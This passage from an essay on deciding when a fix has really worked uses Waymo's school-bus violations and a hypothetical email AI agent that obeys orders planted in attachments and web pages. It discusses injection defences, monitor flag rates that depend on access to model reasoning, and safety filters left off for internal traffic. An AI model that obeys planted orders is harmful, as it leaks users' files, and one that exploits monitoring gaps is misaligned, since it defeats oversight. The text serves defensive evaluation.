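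This incident had a different cause, so it would not count against the November update by the standard of the quality consultants Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez. But it exposed children to the same danger, so a company may have no reason to close the case even after removing the cause it found.

It is also hard to tell whether the violations became rarer. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin counted five violations in the eight weeks after its letter. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced an average of about 7.5 violations in the remaining five weeks. At that rate, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer.

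In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. That could be true even if the fix made incidents much rarer, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks and the query came 50 weeks after the fix. Ignoring school holidays, incidents happening one-fifth as often would still be slightly more numerous over the 50 weeks than over the nine. The regulator keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

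Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, the cars have probably improved, because Austin's old rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time, even excluding the summer holiday. But violations continued for about two months after the November update, so later changes probably account for much of the improvement.

### A plan made before the re-test

On the day it finished installing the update, Waymo told the district that it had fixed the issue. At a rate of 1.5 violations a week, there is only a 5% chance of two school weeks without one. Waymo received its next citation exactly two weeks after the announcement. A developer who decides in advance how long to watch is less likely to announce success too soon.

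Suppose the email company now tries a broader fix. Its software puts markers around all text from outside, whether it comes from an attachment, a calendar invitation or a web page, and the prompt tells the agent to take orders only from its user. The company has 200 customer offices. As a temporary protection, the software holds every outgoing file until someone at the sending office approves it. Staff report about four held files a week that nobody asked the agent to send.

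Before the re-test, the company writes this plan:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Problem | The agent obeys orders that its user did not give |
| Measures | Planted orders obeyed in 400 held-out mailboxes, and reports from offices |
| Smallest worthwhile improvement | 10 percentage points in the mailboxes, and fewer than two reports a week in use |
| Tolerated damage | A loss of at most 2 points on 1,000 ordinary tasks |
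| Observation | Six weeks with the fix in half the offices, then twelve weeks with it in all |
| Who decides | The head of security, who did not work on the fix |
| What reopens the case | A leaked file, an alarm from the weekly count, or a failed re-test after a change of model or software |

The limit on damage should also cover behaviours other than the one repaired. Campbell found that arrests for driving with a suspended licence rose markedly during Connecticut's speeding crackdown, and judges may have become more lenient towards speeders.

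In the re-test, the old version follows 112 of the 400 planted orders and the new version follows 40. The new version ignores the order in 84 mailboxes where the old one followed it, and follows it in 12 where the old one didn't. This is an improvement of 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 22. On the ordinary tasks, the new version succeeds at nine that the old one failed and fails 14 that the old one completed. This is a loss of 0.5 points, and the 90% interval excludes a loss of more than 1.3. The fix has therefore passed the re-test, and observation can begin.

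### How long to watch

The length of observation depends on how often the fault occurred before the fix. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate:

chance of no incidents = e^(−average per week × number of weeks)

With one incident a week on average, three clean weeks happen by chance e⁻³, or 5%, of the time. In general, the developer has to wait about three times the usual gap between incidents:

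| Average before the fix | Clean period needed |
|---|---|
| One a day | 3 days |
| One a week | 3 weeks |
| One a month | 3 months |
| One a year | 3 years |

Keeping a case open for three years to check one fix is impractical, so for rare faults the developer needs either tests that provoke the failure or limits on the harm it can do.

Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez base the monitoring period on how often the process runs, with one month for a daily process, three months for a weekly one and a year for a monthly one. This is better than using the same period for everything, but it does not suit an agent that handles 10,000 emails a day and completes ten repetitions in under two minutes. The frequency of the fault is a better guide. Their warning that most complaints arrive weeks or months late does apply to AI systems, so a quiet period may only mean that the complaints have not arrived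 yet.

The old rate is often uncertain because it comes from a few incidents. If nothing has changed, each incident is equally likely to fall in any week, so the chance that all n of them came before the fix is:

(weeks before / (weeks before + clean weeks after))ⁿ

After four incidents in four weeks, there would be an 11% chance of three weeks without an incident even if the fix had no effect, and a 4% chance of five. These percentages are too low if the company acted because those four weeks were unusually bad. In that case, it should use the incident rate over a longer period, unless a recent update caused the fault.

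A fix that makes a fault rarer without eliminating it won't produce a period with no reports, so the email company chose twelve weeks to give itself enough time to compare the rate with its limit of two reports a week. If reports fall to one a week, it can expect about 12 of them, and the 95% interval for the true rate would then be about 0.5 to 1.7 a week, which is below the limit. The twelve weeks also include at least two month-ends, when offices send payroll files.

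### Publicity, usage and staged release

The number of reports depends on more than how well the system behaves:

reported incidents = opportunities to fail × failure rate × share reported

If customers send half as many messages through the agent, reports will halve without any improvement, so the developer should count incidents per 1,000 messages. The share of failures that users report can also change. Campbell mentions an apparent crime wave in New York in 1965 that turned out to come from an unannounced improvement in record-keeping. Publicity about an AI fault can similarly increase reports, because users start looking for the fault. The publicity can also make users more careful, so fewer failures happen.

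A company can't directly compare flag rates from before and after a change to its automatic monitor. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a monitor that flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A company that removed its monitor's access to the reasoning during the observation period would see far more flagged actions even if its agent behaved as before.

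A staged release can separate these effects from the fix. Campbell suggests introducing a reform in some places first, choosing them at random, and using the last places as a comparison group until their turn comes. The email company picks 100 of its 200 offices by lottery. During the first six weeks, a newspaper writes about agents that obey planted orders:

| | Reports in the six weeks before | Reports in the next six weeks |
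|---|---|---|
| 100 offices that get the fix | 12 | 6 |
| 100 offices that wait | 12 | 24 |

Reports doubled in the offices without the fix, probably because of the newspaper article, and the total rose from 24 to 30. Judging by those offices, the fix prevented 75% of the reports that the first half would have sent. A company that looked only at the total might have concluded that the fix had made things worse. If the fix had no effect and both halves handled similar amounts of mail, the chance of six or fewer of the 30 reports coming from the first half would be less than 0.1%. If a few offices sent most of the reports, this calculation would overstate the certainty, and the company should compare the offices' individual rates.

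The company finds from its logs that four of the 100 offices never received the markers. It installs the markers there and keeps those offices in the first group, because leaving them out would mean the groups were no longer random. It also avoids telling offices which group they are in, since staff who think the problem is solved may stop reporting it.

A fix released gradually still needs a comparison group. Campbell warns that without one, a gradual reform's effects are impossible to distinguish from other slow changes. Waymo's staged update briefly put old and new software on the roads at the same time, but at Austin's rate, 12 days would produce only two or three violations, too few for a comparison.

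### A simple control chart

Once all the offices have the fix, there is no comparison group left. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, helps to distinguish a real change from ordinary ups and downs. The company plots the number of reports each week, draws a line at the average, and adds a limit:

upper limit = average + 3 × √average

The square root appears because, for independent incidents, the variance of the weekly count equals its average. Before the fix, the average was four, so the upper limit was ten. The lower limit was not useful because 4 − 6 is below zero. One week without reports therefore proved little, but eight weeks in a row below the average would have happened by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

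In the twelve weeks after the full release, interest in the newspaper story fades and offices send 12 reports. The new average is one a week and the limit is four, so the company investigates if it receives five or more reports in a week. If nothing changes, this will happen by chance about once in five years. If the fault returns at its old rate of four a week, there is a 37% chance of an alarm each week, and the company will notice after about three weeks on average. If the rate only rises from one to two, the average delay is about 19 weeks. The company can shorten the delay by also investigating whenever reports are above the average for eight weeks in a row.

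The company should not keep recalculating the average from recent weeks, because if the fault slowly returned, the limit would rise with it. If usage varies a lot, the company should plot incidents per message. For very rare faults, it should plot the number of messages between incidents.

A threshold like this also determines when to look again at a fault that seems harmless. OpenAI measured ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" in November 2025 and did not find it especially alarming. It investigated again only after the release of GPT-5.4, too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5.

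### Five verdicts

When the observation period ends, the head of security chooses one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | Logs show that the change is missing from some or all systems | Install it and start the check again |
| No effect shown | The old and new versions do not differ by the minimum set in advance | Keep the protections and test more, or try another remedy |
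| Improved for unknown reasons | The system does well on new tasks and in use, but there is no fair comparison with the old version | Use the system as it is, but do not credit or copy the fix |
| Improvement due to the change | A side-by-side test on held-out tasks or a randomised release shows the gain | Keep the fix, and test it again before using it elsewhere |
| Cause confirmed | The diagnosis also made predictions that rival explanations did not, and restoring the cause brought the failures back | Look for the same cause in other systems, and remove temporary protections one at a time |

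A fix can be "not carried out" in a small part of a system for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters were off for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) attributes this to an "internal use" flag on the traffic. However well the filters did in tests, they could not protect exchanges that never passed through them. Developers therefore need to keep checking that a fix is active on all kinds of traffic.

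"No effect shown" can describe two different results. If the interval for the fix's effect runs from −5 to 20 points, the test was too small, and more runs may show that the fix works. If the interval runs from −1 to 2 points and the fix needed to gain 10, the developer can abandon it.

The email company has shown that its change caused the improvement. To find out whether the missing boundaries caused the original problem, it tests the two parts of the fix separately. The old version obeyed 112 of the 400 orders. The agent obeys 100 with only the markers added and 46 with only the sentence added. Because the markers alone made little difference, the agent's main problem was not that it couldn't see where outside text began, and the company keeps its verdict at "improvement due to the change".

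Closing the case depends on the remaining risk as well as the verdict, which describes the evidence. The agent still tries to send about one unwanted file a week, so the head of security closes the case on the condition that the hold on outgoing files becomes permanent. The company will also test the fix on its calendar agent before using it there. Three months later, the supplier replaces the model. The new one obeys 88 of the 400 planted orders, and the company reopens the case before any file has leaked.

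### The costs of closing too early and too late

If a developer closes the case too early, the fault remains and people stop looking for it. But demanding full proof first makes users wait for a fix that may already work. Developers can shorten that wait by installing a promising fix at once and leaving the case open. Lifting a temporary restriction usually requires stronger evidence than installing the fix.

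Suppose a restriction costs $10,000 a week and one more check, which would settle the question, takes four weeks. Lifting the restriction while the fault is still there would cost $1 million. Lifting it now is cheaper on average only if:

chance that the fault remains < cost of waiting / (cost of waiting + cost of lifting too early)

The right side is 40,000 / 1,040,000, or about 4%. If lifting the restriction too early would cost only $60,000, the right side would be 40%, and a moderately convincing test would be enough.

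The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. No Waymo car had hit anyone because of the fault. Human drivers break the same law, and five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident. How often humans do this is relevant to whether driverless cars should be on the road, but it isn't evidence that the fix worked. After the citation on 1 December, a short suspension during school hours would have been the safer choice.

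With other faults, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a fix. After problems around construction zones, it limited freeway driving until it could identify the root causes (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and resuming freeway service on 25 June. When the cars risked driving into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

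The developer is justified in acting at once when each further failure could seriously hurt someone. It can introduce several emergency measures together without knowing which of them works, and find out later by running the old version in a simulator, where the measures can be removed one at a time. A comparison group in real use is acceptable only if something else protects it, as the hold on outgoing files protects the email company's offices that are still waiting for the fix.

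### Committing to the problem

People who have promised that a fix will work have a reason to avoid finding out that it failed. Campbell calls officials in this position "trapped administrators". He advises them to argue that the problem is serious without claiming to be certain of the answer. They can then propose to try one policy for, say, five years and switch to another if there is no significant improvement. A failed first attempt does not threaten their jobs, because they are expected to keep trying until something helps.

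An AI company can follow this advice by naming the case after the problem. A case called "Add markers to outside text" is finished once the markers are in place, while one called "Agent obeys orders from strangers" stays open if the markers fail. Having a second remedy ready before the first result arrives also helps. Campbell wanted evaluations to compare policies rather than judge individual administrators, because he expected people who felt threatened to sabotage the measurements.

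His ironic advice to trapped administrators includes starting in the worst year, collecting testimonials from grateful participants, or counting only the people who completed a programme and comparing them with those who dropped out. The email company could likewise quote satisfied customers, or leave out offices that switched the fix off because the agent had become too suspicious.

Campbell offers no evidence that officials who follow his advice evaluate their programmes more honestly, and a company may fear that customers or courts will hold any admission of doubt against it. Campbell also wanted critics to be able to add their own measures. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded passing cars, so the public did not have to rely on Waymo's word that it had solved the problem.
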